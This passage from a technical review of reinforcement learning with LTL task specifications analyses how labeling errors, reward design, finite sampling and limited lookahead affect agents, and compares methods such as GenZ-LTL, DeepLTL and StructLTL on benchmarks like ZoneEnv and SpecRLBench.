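The results for the two categories are therefore almost the same. GenZ-LTL averaged 55.8 accepting visits on the response tasks and 54.9 on the recurrence tasks, with violation rates of 5% and 4%. DeepLTL averaged 43.9 and 44.6 visits, with violation rates of 32% and 34%. In ZoneEnv, both categories test the same thing, and neither can show whether an agent is reacting to an event or going around in a loop. The LetterWorld response tasks, however, add requirements, such as avoiding d after each visit to the letter a until the robot reaches e.

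### When the labels are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the labeling function as a classifier. This description is useful because classifiers make mistakes, and the agent's reward depends on the classifier's output. Reward machines, which are automata that give reward as they change state, also depend on labels, so labeling mistakes can affect their rewards too.

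Even rare errors can matter because the tracker acts on every label, and a single false report can permanently satisfy an F ("eventually") formula or violate a G ("always") formula. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a parcel in 1% of steps, independently of everything else. Over a 75-step episode, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%. A robot that never moved would complete F parcel, according to the labels, in more than half of its episodes. With the same error rate for stairs, a robot that stayed away from stairs would still fail G ¬stairs in about 53% of episodes.

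Missed detections have different effects. If a detector overlooks a parcel in 10% of steps, again independently, a robot that waits beside the parcel for three steps has a 99.9% chance of getting credit for it. But if the detector overlooks the stairs in 10% of steps, one in ten brief contacts goes unpenalized, and the agent could learn that crossing a corner of the staircase is penalized less than it should be.

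Detector errors that depend on the state are worse than random ones because a policy can learn to seek them out. If the detector always mistakes a certain kind of brown box for a parcel, and these boxes are usually closer than the parcels, a policy that drives to the nearest such box gets more discounted reward than a policy that fetches parcels. It would also get a perfect success rate in any test that used the same detector. Only labels from an independent source, such as a person watching the episodes, would reveal the mistake.

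SpecRLBench avoids this problem because its labels come from the simulator's state, which also makes the comparison between methods cleaner. But its scores are for agents with perfect labels, and a robot that relied on a camera could do considerably worse with the same policy.

### What the reward favors

Even with the right formula and correct labels, training might favor the wrong behavior. DeepLTL trains the agent with a reward of +1 for completing its whole sequence of subgoals and −1 for producing a label in the current avoid set. Either event ends the episode, and the reward is 0 at all other steps.

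Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the robot has two routes to its final subgoal. One takes 20 steps and always works, so it is worth 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The other takes 5 steps but has a 10% chance of a violation at its end. It is worth

0.95^5 × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.62.

The return-maximizing agent takes the short route and violates the formula in one episode out of ten, although it could have satisfied the formula every time. In the earlier example with the dead end, the agent received no penalty for failing. Here it loses a full point for each violation, but the time saved still outweighs the penalty.

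In general, under these rewards, a route that saves k steps is better than a route with no risk if its chance of a violation at the end is below (1 − γ^k)/2. For the 15 steps saved here, the limit is about 27%. Jackermeier and Abate used a discount factor of 0.998 for ZoneEnv, so delay reduces the reward less. The limit is then only 1.5% for saving 15 steps, but 13% for saving 150. DeepLTL took between about 100 and 300 steps on the ZoneEnv test formulas, so a difference of 150 steps between routes is plausible. These figures describe the best policy under the reward, and a trained network may take more or less risk.

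The same preference can affect which plan DeepLTL chooses, because the value function that scores the sequences estimates the discounted reward from training. A sequence can therefore score low because it is dangerous or just because it is long.

In the example, raising the penalty for a violation above about 4.4 points would make the agent take the safe route. But the right penalty depends on the environment. If the short route had a 1% risk of violation, the penalty would have to exceed about 53 points. With a penalty that large, a robot whose only route carried a 2% risk would get a better return by standing still, so it would never complete the task.

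Sometimes no penalty works. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state. It can choose between two actions:

- Action 1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, so it always fails the task.
- Action 2 leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, and otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever.

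The discount factor is 0.8, reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, and each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, so being trapped forever gives a total discounted penalty of 5r. When p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes action 2 the better choice, as it should be. When p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r for action 2 but only r for action 1. The agent therefore prefers action 1, which always fails, to action 2, which succeeds 70% of the time, and raising r strengthens that preference.

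This happens because the reward adds up the steps spent in bad states, while the task depends only on whether there are any. An automaton solves this part of the problem by recording the first violation, so that the program can penalize it once. DeepLTL does this by ending the training episode, but that doesn't remove the effect of discounting.

For endless tasks, moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not solve the problem either. Jackermeier and Abate give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which one action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Another action has a 99% chance of leading to a loop that visits one at every step and a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. If each accepting visit gives a reward of 1, the certain action has an expected return of 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one 0.99/(1 − γ). The risky action is better whenever γ is above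 about 0.01, which includes any value used in practice, because getting rewards twice as often more than makes up for the occasional failure.

Eventual discounting corrects the ranking in this example because it does not count the steps between visits to accepting states. A run that keeps visiting accepting states earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. The certain action is worth this amount and the risky action is worth 99% of it, so the ranking matches the probabilities of satisfying the formula.

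Jackermeier and Abate also extend a known guarantee for eventual discounting from one formula to a distribution of formulas. The satisfaction probability of the best policy under this reward falls short of the best possible one by at most

2 ln(1/γ) × O.

Here O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in episodes that fail. For F parcel, O is zero because an episode that reaches the accepting state has already succeeded, so the reward matches the objective exactly. For endless tasks, O can be large. With γ at 0.998, the loss is at most 4 percentage points when O is 10, but when O is 250 the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to add eventual discounting to DeepLTL but leave the experiments to future work.

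Researchers call a reward scheme faithful if maximizing the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Yang and colleagues discuss several methods whose learned policy becomes optimal for the formula only as one or more adjustable parameters approach certain values. This guarantee applies to the best policy under the reward, but an agent may not find that policy in a limited number of trials.

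### What a finite number of trials can establish

Littman and colleagues illustrate this problem with the formula G good, "always stay in the good state". The agent chooses between two actions, each with an unknown probability of keeping it in the good state at each step. Suppose that probability is exactly 1 for the first action and 0.9999 for the second. The first action satisfies the formula with certainty, while the second almost surely violates it eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Yet in 1,000 trials of the second action, the agent has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. More trials would reveal this action's failures, but for any number of trials, there is a failure rate so low that the agent would likely see none.

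Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A formula has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning algorithm if and only if the first H steps of a trace, for some fixed H, always determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. For any ε and δ, a PAC algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, learn a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment with those numbers of states and actions.

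The formula a ∧ X a qualifies because its truth depends only on the first two steps. The formulas F a, G a and F(parcel ∧ F hammer) do not.

The argument for F h, "eventually reach h", uses two environments that mirror each other. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action does which. Until the agent has seen at least one transition out of the starting state, it has no information about which environment it is in and can only guess. An algorithm that is to succeed in both environments with probability 1 − δ therefore needs at least

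N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for all environments.

Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms in this environment, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and using up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy eventually rose toward 1, but smaller values required more samples. According to Yang and colleagues, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a weaker version of the theorem at around the same time.

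The theorem rules out a guarantee of learning F h that requires no knowledge of the important transitions. It does not imply that agents usually fail to learn F h, since a moderate number of samples is enough when those transitions are common. One alternative is to assume a lower limit on the transition probabilities, so that no important event can be arbitrarily rare. Another is to accept a best-effort guarantee, where the algorithm outputs a bound on how far its policy is from optimal. In the worst case, though, the bound may show only that the satisfaction probability is within 1 of the optimum, which is true of any policy.

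Littman and colleagues change the meaning of the operators. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step, so "always good" means "good until a randomly chosen deadline". If the chance of expiring is 10% per step, the deadline comes after about ten steps on average. An action that fails once in 10,000 steps then has a satisfaction probability only about 0.1 percentage points below that of an action that never fails. The agent can be close to optimal without telling the two apart, but an author who meant "always" now has a formula under which they are almost equally good.

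Benchmarks make a similar change when they end episodes after a set time without writing the limit into the formula. LetterWorld's limit is 75 steps, so the task F c becomes "reach c within 75 steps", which can always be decided by step 75. This is a sensible objective for a robot, and a success still proves that the trace satisfies F c. But a failure doesn't prove that the robot would never have reached c, since it might have done so at step 76.

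The time limit matters more for endless tasks because no finite episode can establish success. For these tasks, SpecRLBench replaces the success rate with the violation rate and the average number of accepting visits in episodes without a violation.

A low violation rate per episode can also be misleading, because the risk accumulates over longer runs. GenZ-LTL's rate of 5% on the ZoneEnv response tasks means that 95% of episodes ended without a violation. If the risk were constant over time, only about 60% (0.95^10) of episodes ten times as long would end without one. Over an infinite run, the probability of satisfying the formula as written would be zero, even though the agent was far better than its competitors and perhaps good enough for an eight-hour shift.

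The results for F G blue, "reach blue and stay there", have the same limitation. After committing to stay, DeepLTL remained in the zone for 563 steps on average, and GCRL-LTL for 266. This is good evidence that DeepLTL stays longer, but a finite run can't show that an agent would stay forever. An author who needs a robot to hold its position for ten minutes would do better to specify ten minutes, because a test can check that.

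### Making a coarse specification more precise

A specification can also match its author's intention but give the agent too little guidance to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pass through a middle region to reach a goal. Part of that region is a trap the robot cannot escape. Reaching the trap completes the first subgoal, so training a policy on that subgoal alone does not teach it to avoid the trap.

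Their program, AutoSpec, tries to repair such specifications automatically. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks that combines reach-avoid subgoals by sequence and choice. A program first turns the specification into a graph whose edges are subgoals, and a learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries four changes in order and keeps the first that brings the success rate above the threshold:

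1. It narrows the target region to the area that successful attempts reached, and removes areas where the robot got into trouble from the safe region.
2. It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful attempts.
3. It separates the starting positions that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side as a new starting region.
4. It adds an alternative route through other regions that are already in the specification.

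Ambadkar and colleagues tested these changes one at a time in small grids of rooms. Excluding a trap from a target region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%, and restricting the starting positions raised it from 40% to 80%. In a harder task with 100 rooms and several possible routes, AutoSpec raised the estimated success rate from almost zero to about 60% when used with DiRL, a learning algorithm that explores the edges systematically.

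That estimate is the product of the success rates on the edges of the best path. It is accurate only if the robot starts each edge from positions like those where the previous policy leaves it. The trap example shows how much the starting position can matter.

AutoSpec also needs some successful attempts to learn from. With LSTS, another algorithm, which spreads its exploration over all edges, the robot never completed some of the edges in the 100-room task. AutoSpec therefore had no successes to use in computing a better specification, and it reported that it could not refine the task. Ambadkar and colleagues note that no sound refinement method can always find a solution, because the underlying problem is undecidable.

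Soundness here means that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Ambadkar and colleagues prove this for all four changes. The guarantee is useful to a user whose original specification was right, because a program that rewrites a task to make it easier to learn might otherwise replace it with a different task.

However, the guarantee is relative to the original specification. Suppose the author writes "achieve parcel, then achieve hammer" and wants the robot to leave the hammer alone until it has the parcel. The trajectory that touches the hammer first satisfies the original, and the refined version may accept it too without contradicting the theorem. AutoSpec might exclude that trajectory, but only if doing so made the task easier to learn, because it chooses changes by success rate and has no other information about what the author wanted.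 Errors in the labels can also carry over. AutoSpec only shrinks target regions, so if the author drew a region around the wrong room, the refined target will be in the wrong room too.

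## Can an agent score well without using the whole specification?

A simple way to test whether an agent uses its instructions is to remove them and see whether its score drops. Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, using games from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. The player had to find ingredients and cook a meal by choosing text commands, and each game's text included instructions such as a recipe. Removing the instructions made little difference to the scores of the leading agents of the time, which usually failed to finish the task either way.

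One likely explanation is that these games give points for individual steps. An agent can earn some of those points with habits that work in most kitchens, such as picking up any food it sees, and may need the recipe only to finish the meal.

Tuli and colleagues then gave an agent its instructions as an LTL formula and tracked how much of the formula remained. This agent did better than the earlier ones in experiments with more than 500 games. Because the change combined an explicit formula with progress tracking, the improvement alone doesn't show which of them mattered more. These are also early results from small networks in one family of games, so they are weak evidence about more recent agents. But they clearly show that the earlier agents' scores hardly depended on the instructions.

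An agent in ZoneEnv could not score well if it ignored its formula completely, because it would have no information about which color to visit. It could still score well while ignoring part of the formula, most easily the subgoals after the current one.

### A choice that depends on the last subgoal

The conveyor-belt task can expose this, since only its last subgoal tells the two belts apart. A policy that is blind to that subgoal must take the upper belt with the same probability p in both tasks. With the hammer in the upper room, the wrench in the lower one and the two tasks equally common, its success rate is at most

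½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

A policy that picks a belt at random therefore gets the same average as one that always takes the same belt. Separate scores for the two tasks would distinguish them, because the random policy would succeed about half the time on each task, while the other would always succeed on one and never on the other.

Abate and colleagues used this limit to check SemLTL's feature for pairs of propositions, which indicates what will still matter after the next subgoal. The full agent quickly learned to choose the right belt, but an agent trained without the feature reached only 50%. More training would not have helped, because the other features have the same values for both tasks at the junction.

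In *JAXOLOTL*, from September 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues ran a longer version of this test on all six methods. They trained each method ten times with different random seeds, because runs with otherwise identical settings can produce very different policies. They tested each policy for 512 episodes per task. This much repetition was practical because their code trains ten GenZ-LTL policies in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. In a check on ZoneEnv, the new implementations' success rates were within about 1.1 percentage points of the originals'.

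The longer test takes place in a small grid called ConveyorWorldSimple. The agent chooses one of two belts in its first step and cannot leave it afterwards. Its task has the form

F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₖ)).

The first k − 1 subgoals lie in the right order along both belts. The last subgoal is either a, which is only in room A, or b, which is only in room B. With k = 32, the right first step therefore depends on a subgoal 31 places later in the list.

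With k = 1, the last subgoal is also the current one, so every method can take it into account. For every larger k, up to 32, the success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL dropped to 50%, while those of the other four methods generally stayed high.

GCRL-LTL scored 50% even though its planner uses the complete sequence of subgoals, because the planner cannot specify which belt the network should use.

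So LTL2Action, DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL can all use a distant subgoal. But the test makes this easier, because success always depends on the last subgoal and the belt ensures the correct order once the agent has chosen. SemLTL, for example, needs information only about whether a or b comes up later, not when. Jackermeier and colleagues also adapted LTL2Action's network to the length of the task, using 2k + 1 rounds of message passing (65 for the longest tasks) so that information about the last subgoal could reach the top of a very deep formula.

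### When purple zones remove green ones

ZoneEnv-NM, which Jackermeier and colleagues introduced in their StructLTL paper, poses the same problem in a continuous world. It works like ZoneEnv, except that the robot's first visit to a purple zone removes every green zone until the episode ends. No formula includes this rule, so the robot has to learn it from experience.

One of the ten finite test formulas in *JAXOLOTL* is

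F((purple ∨ yellow) ∧ F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green)).

A single visit to purple completes the first two subgoals but makes the third impossible. The robot can succeed only by going to yellow, then red, then green.

The ten formulas differ in how much they test this kind of foresight. Three don't require green. Two require green, but the robot has no reason to visit purple first, so it only has to avoid driving through a purple zone by accident. In the other five, purple is either a required subgoal or one of the options, and the robot fails if it goes there too early.

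This table compares the average success rates with those on the standard ZoneEnv tasks.

| Method | ZoneEnv | ZoneEnv-NM |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 95% | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | 100% with observation reduction, 96% without | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | 83% | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | 43% | 44.2% |

GenZ-LTL has two entries for ZoneEnv because Jackermeier and colleagues tested it with and without observation reduction, which merges its sensor readings. In discussing ZoneEnv-NM, they do not specify which version scored 70.0%. The drop is large either way, at 30 or 26 points depending on the version.

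The two methods that handle one subgoal at a time are among the best on ZoneEnv but fall well behind StructLTL and DeepLTL on ZoneEnv-NM. A policy that always succeeded on the five easier formulas and succeeded half the time on the other five would score 75%, not far above GenZ-LTL's result. *JAXOLOTL* gives only averages for these tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

GCRL-LTL's planner could in principle have helped here, because it estimates how well the robot can get from one target to the next. But Jackermeier and colleagues train this estimate on states the robot passes through on its way to the first target. The green zones are still there while the robot is on its way to a purple zone, so the estimate may be too high for going to purple and then green.

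The table is a limited measure of foresight. ZoneEnv-NM has its own list of formulas, so each pair of scores differs in the tasks as well as in the rule about purple. A small drop in score also does not necessarily show that an agent plans ahead. LTL2Action scores about the same in both worlds because it fails more than half the time in each.

### Having the information and using it

SemLTL scored lower on ZoneEnv-NM than GenZ-LTL, although its network receives information about later subgoals and GenZ-LTL's doesn't. Take the test formula

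F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red,

which requires all four colors in any order. After a visit to purple, the remaining task is F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red. SemLTL's feature for the pair (purple, green) is therefore 1 at the start, a sign that green will still be necessary after purple. To benefit from this, the network has to learn that purple zones remove green ones and that it should visit green first whenever this feature is high. Its only feedback is whether the whole episode eventually succeeded.

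Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that giving a policy the full task is not enough to make it plan ahead, because the policy must still learn to use the information. The conveyor experiments support this by ruling out the explanation that SemLTL's features are useless for planning ahead. But some of SemLTL's failures on ZoneEnv-NM probably have more ordinary causes, since it also fails in 17% of episodes in the standard ZoneEnv, where purple zones do no harm.

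A harder version of the conveyor test shows the same result for all four methods that receive later subgoals. In the original ConveyorWorld, the agent must first find its way to a belt. Once in a room, it must find the tile for each subgoal and visit the tiles in order, and it gets no reward until it has visited them all. Jackermeier and colleagues tested sequences of up to ten subgoals, and success rates fell sharply as the sequences got longer.

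For each method, training runs ended in one of three ways. Some produced a policy that always succeeded, some produced a policy that always entered the same room, and the rest never learned to earn any reward. Some agents in this last group stayed in the starting room. As the sequences got longer, the results shifted from policies that always succeeded toward one-room policies, and then toward policies that earned nothing.

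A run might get stuck with one room because always going to room A earns a reward on half of the tasks. To discover that room B is better for the other half, the agent has to enter B and complete the sequence there by trial and error. Until it does, trying B only reduces its reward. Jackermeier and colleagues also tried starting with easier tasks, but this did not improve the results because many runs failed to learn even the simplest ones.

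An average over these runs can be misleading. Suppose three of ten runs learn the task perfectly, four always go to the same room and succeed half the time, and three earn nothing. The average success rate is 50%, the same as if all ten policies ignored the last subgoal, even though three of the trained policies use it every time.

### What an average can conceal

The opposite mistake is also possible. Say that a tenth of the test tasks need lookahead, meaning that a later subgoal affects how the agent should pursue the current one. A policy that ignores later subgoals completes half of these tasks and all the others. Its success rate is

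0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This 95% is the same as StructLTL's score on the standard ZoneEnv tasks. A policy could also get 95% by planning ahead perfectly but making a steering mistake in one episode out of twenty. On a test where every task needed lookahead, that policy would still get 95%, but the one that doesn't plan ahead would get only 50%.

More generally, if a share q of the tasks needs lookahead, and the policy completes a share s of those and all the others, it scores

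1 − q(1 − s).

With s at one half, the score is 99.5% if one task in a hundred needs lookahead and 75% if half of them do. The score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's designers include. A blind policy does much worse on a task that requires several such choices in a row. With three independent choices between two options, it would succeed in one episode out of eight.

Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Those in *JAXOLOTL* measure how much the average varies between training runs on a fixed list of tasks. If all ten policies ignored later subgoals and otherwise worked perfectly, all ten would score about 95% in the example. The interval would be very narrow, but it wouldn't show how the policies would score on a different mix of tasks.

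The choice of average also matters. Jackermeier and colleagues use the mean over tasks instead of a more robust statistic such as the median, so that poor results on hard tasks still count. If an agent scored 100% on nine tasks and 50% on one, the median would be 100%, which would hide the weakness. The mean would fall to 95%, although it wouldn't show which task lowered it.

In the StructLTL paper, Jackermeier and colleagues tested the methods on eight finite ZoneEnv-NM tasks and reported each score separately, which revealed a weakness in GenZ-LTL that a combined score would not show. They identify three of the tasks as requiring the agent to consider later subgoals. With observation reduction, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49%, 65% and 51% of episodes on those three, and in 92% to 100% on the other five.

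The averages for the two groups make the contrast with StructLTL clear:

| Method | Five other tasks | Three lookahead tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| GenZ-LTL, with observation reduction | 96% | 55% | 81% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| GenZ-LTL, without observation reduction | 91% | 54% | 77% |
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% | 49% |

StructLTL and GenZ-LTL with reduced observations tie on the five other tasks, so a benchmark containing only those tasks would have given no reason to prefer either. Comparing these five tasks with the three lookahead tasks is also less confounded than comparing ZoneEnv with ZoneEnv-NM, because each row describes the same trained policies in the same world. The tasks still differ in other ways, but StructLTL does only slightly worse on the lookahead tasks, which suggests that they are not much harder for an agent that can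 plan ahead.

Observation reduction makes almost no difference on the three lookahead tasks, as one would expect if the problem is missing information about the future. Neither version of GenZ-LTL receives any such information.

### The case for one subgoal at a time

Guo and colleagues present GenZ-LTL's approach as the more effective design as well as a way to simplify training. They argue that once the subgoal is fixed, the agent only needs to know which states to reach and which to avoid. Observation reduction builds on this idea.

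The results in *JAXOLOTL* give the design considerable support. The following table lists average success rates on the tasks that can finish. FrankaZoneEnv simulates a seven-joint robot arm that moves its gripper into colored spheres. In Warehouse, a robot drives between regions and picks up or drops crates and vases.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
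| GenZ-LTL, with observation reduction | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, without observation reduction | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |

Where observation reduction is possible, GenZ-LTL is nearly perfect and outperforms every other method. In LetterWorld, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL without the reduction also outperform every method that receives later subgoals.

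The advantage is even clearer on tasks that require the agent to visit several zones repeatedly. In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL completed an average of 6.5 rounds with the reduction and 5.0 without it, while GCRL-LTL completed 5.7, StructLTL 3.7, DeepLTL 3.0 and SemLTL 2.6. A policy that pursues one target at a time can therefore do very well on these repeating tasks.

But much of GenZ-LTL's lead on finite tasks comes from the reduction. Without it, GenZ-LTL is only slightly ahead of StructLTL in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, 12 points behind in Warehouse and 49 behind in FrankaZoneEnv. Its average there has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 22 points, but even the top of that range is well below StructLTL's 94%.

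The width of these intervals also shows how much the training runs differ. With ten runs, the half-width of the interval is about 0.72 times the standard deviation of the runs' scores. GCRL-LTL's half-width in FrankaZoneEnv is 27 points, so the standard deviation is about 38 points. The policies therefore vary widely in quality, and their average of 55% probably describes few of them well.

The step counts in the StructLTL paper also suggest that GenZ-LTL's speed comes from reducing its observations. In ZoneEnv-NM, Jackermeier and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL with reduced observations took 3% to 24% fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight finite tasks. Without the reduction, it took more steps than StructLTL on all eight. These counts include only successful episodes, so they omit the layouts where GenZ-LTL failed on the three lookahead tasks. The comparison is fairer on the other five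 tasks, where both methods usually succeed.

Observation reduction works because the one-subgoal design gives the agent only one thing to reach at a time. A designer could perhaps add a third signal for the next target, which would let the network plan ahead somewhat while keeping the observation small, though none of the six methods does this.

The argument for the reduction also relies on an assumption that fails in ZoneEnv-NM. Suppose the current subgoal is to reach green and avoid red. The reduced observation leaves out purple, because purple is neither a target nor forbidden by the formula. But the robot must still avoid purple zones, because entering one removes its target. This problem arises even when there are no later subgoals. A policy with the full observation could learn to steer around the purple zones, but the reduced observation doesn't show where they are.

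Treating forbidden labels as a hard constraint doesn't solve this problem either. The constraint covers only labels that the automaton marks as leading away from success. It misses dangers that come from how the environment works rather than from the formula, such as the wrong conveyor belt, or a purple zone when the formula requires purple and green in any order.

### When ignoring later subgoals is harmless

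Whether an agent can safely ignore later subgoals depends on the environment. Write W(s) for the probability that the agent completes the rest of the task if it is in state s when it finishes the current subgoal. Its probability of completing the whole task is

the sum over all states s of P(the current subgoal ends in s) × W(s).

A policy based only on the current subgoal favors actions that are likely to complete it, regardless of the state s in which it ends, and so ignores the factor W(s). If W(s) is the same for every state in which the subgoal can end, ignoring it does not reduce the agent's performance, because the best policy for the current subgoal is also best for the whole task.

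LetterWorld comes close to this. Reaching one letter doesn't remove another, and the layouts guarantee that the agent can get to every square without crossing a letter. W(s) is therefore high almost everywhere, and an agent that ignores the future mainly loses time. For example, suppose the nearest a is 5 steps away and 12 steps from the nearest b, while another a is 7 steps away and next to a b. An agent that always goes to the nearest a needs 17 steps instead of 8. It usually still succeeds within the 75-step limit, although several such detours in a long task could use up the time.

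In the conveyor-belt building, W(s) is 1 in one room and 0 in the other. In ZoneEnv-NM, it drops to 0 when the robot enters a purple zone while it still needs a green one. The kind of policy that works well in LetterWorld relies on a shortcut. It does well as long as finishing the current subgoal leaves the later ones achievable, but it fails when the subgoals interact.

This is also why a high score in LetterWorld or the standard ZoneEnv is weak evidence that an agent can handle tasks with interacting subgoals. In those two environments, training does little to encourage a policy to use later subgoals, even if its network receives them. A method like DeepLTL might still learn to use them, perhaps to save time, but its success rate would barely change if it didn't.

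An author who knows about an interaction can sometimes write it into the formula. For the task of visiting all four colors in ZoneEnv-NM, adding

¬purple U green

tells the agent to stay out of purple until it has been to green. Purple is then a forbidden label for as long as it matters, and GenZ-LTL can avoid it without knowing anything about later subgoals. This moves the planning from the agent to the author. It works if the author knows about the interaction and a suitable proposition exists. For the conveyor belts, the labeling function would need a proposition such as "the robot is on the lower belt", and the author would have to know in advance which room contains the hammer.

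## What happens on specifications unlike those in training?

An agent that copes with one kind of difference between test and training formulas may fail at another. Suppose the warehouse robot trained on chains of up to three objects, such as "parcel, then hammer". A test formula could differ from these in several ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Combination of known subgoals | "Hammer, then wrench", if training never paired the two |
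| Length | Five objects in a row |
| Automaton shape | Two chains that the robot may interleave |
| Number of propositions | A building with twenty kinds of object instead of ten |
| Symbols | A drill, which no training formula mentioned |
| Dynamics | Legs instead of wheels, or shelves that move |

Papers in this field often claim "zero-shot generalization", meaning that a policy can perform a new task without further training. In the GenZ-LTL paper, Guo and colleagues claim it for arbitrary LTL specifications, which covers the first three rows. They sample training subgoals from all possible ones, and the propositions stay the same at test time, so only the arrangement of subgoals is new. "Arbitrary" refers to the formulas the system accepts, which it may not always satisfy because the greedy choice of subgoals can miss a solution.

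New symbols are a separate matter. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo and colleagues list adaptation to unseen propositions among the problems that researchers have hardly explored.

Whether a formula counts as new also depends on what the network receives. One of the ZoneEnv formulas in SpecRLBench is

¬(green ∨ yellow) U ((¬green U magenta) ∧ F blue).

A robot that drives through yellow, then magenta, then blue satisfies the formula, even though the formula seems to ban yellow at the start. The ban never applies because the part after the first "until" is already true at the first step. The formula is equivalent to (¬green U magenta) ∧ F blue. The two versions have the same smallest automaton but different parse trees. Unless a program simplifies the longer version first, it could be new to LTL2Action even if LTL2Action had trained on the shorter one.

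### From familiar to unfamiliar formulas

SpecRLBench, from April 2026, has 19 environment variants, including LetterWorld, ZoneEnv with three kinds of robot, a robot arm, and versions with camera images, moving zones or several robots. Guo and colleagues compared five methods using each method's original code, with the same policy network size and 15 million training steps for all. They trained each method five times and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The same group developed GenZ-LTL, but it was also nearly perfect on standard tasks in the independent tests in *JAXOLOTL* when it could use observation reduction.

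For each environment, the benchmark has five formulas from the training distribution and five from outside it. A familiar one for ZoneEnv is

¬(green ∨ yellow) U (magenta ∧ (¬green U blue)),

which means going to magenta and then blue, with some colors to avoid on the way. An unfamiliar one is

¬(yellow ∨ magenta) U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U (green ∧ F(magenta ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F blue)))))).

It requires blue, green, magenta, yellow and blue again. These labels fit some methods better than others. GenZ-LTL, for example, trains on single subgoals and never on whole formulas.

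Every method did worse on the unfamiliar formulas, but by very different amounts. The first two columns of numbers are success rates in ZoneEnv. The third is a rough prediction of how much success should drop from length alone, which is explained below. The last two show how the methods failed on unfamiliar formulas.

| Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Predicted from length | Violations, unfamiliar | Out of time, unfamiliar |
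|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% | 40% | 56% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% | 11% | 26% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to automata and subgoal sequences that the training formulas did not cover. But the five unfamiliar formulas are also longer. Each has five subgoals, while two of the familiar ones have two and the other three have three. A longer task gives the agent more chances to fail, even if it is otherwise familiar. If the agent completes each subgoal with the same probability p, its average success rate is (2p² + 3p³)/5 on the familiar formulas and p⁵ on the unfamiliar ones. DeepLTL's score of 84% on the familiar formulas gives a p of about 0.935, so its expected score on the unfamiliar ones is 71%, the same as its actual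 score.

The same calculation also closely predicts DeepLTL's success rates in the other two environments. It predicts 70% in LetterWorld, where DeepLTL scored 70%, and 96% with the robot arm, where it scored 95%. Ordinary mistakes adding up could therefore explain all of DeepLTL's failures. The match doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs caused none of them, because the calculation treats all subgoals as equally hard and ignores the time limit.

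Length alone cannot explain the results of LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings. With the robot arm, RAD-embeddings dropped from 96% to 75%, although the result expected from length alone is 92%. LTL2Action dropped from 37% to zero. Both networks receive an encoding of the whole remaining task, so an unfamiliar structure can affect every action they take.

GCRL-LTL differs because its network only ever receives the name of one target, so a longer formula gives it no new inputs. Its success rate in ZoneEnv still fell by 22 points, but 20 of those points came from episodes that ran out of time. Even its successful episodes took an average of 726 steps out of a limit of 1,000. The drop was mostly due to the agent being too slow to complete five subgoals, which is a weakness, rather than to it interpreting the formula incorrectly.

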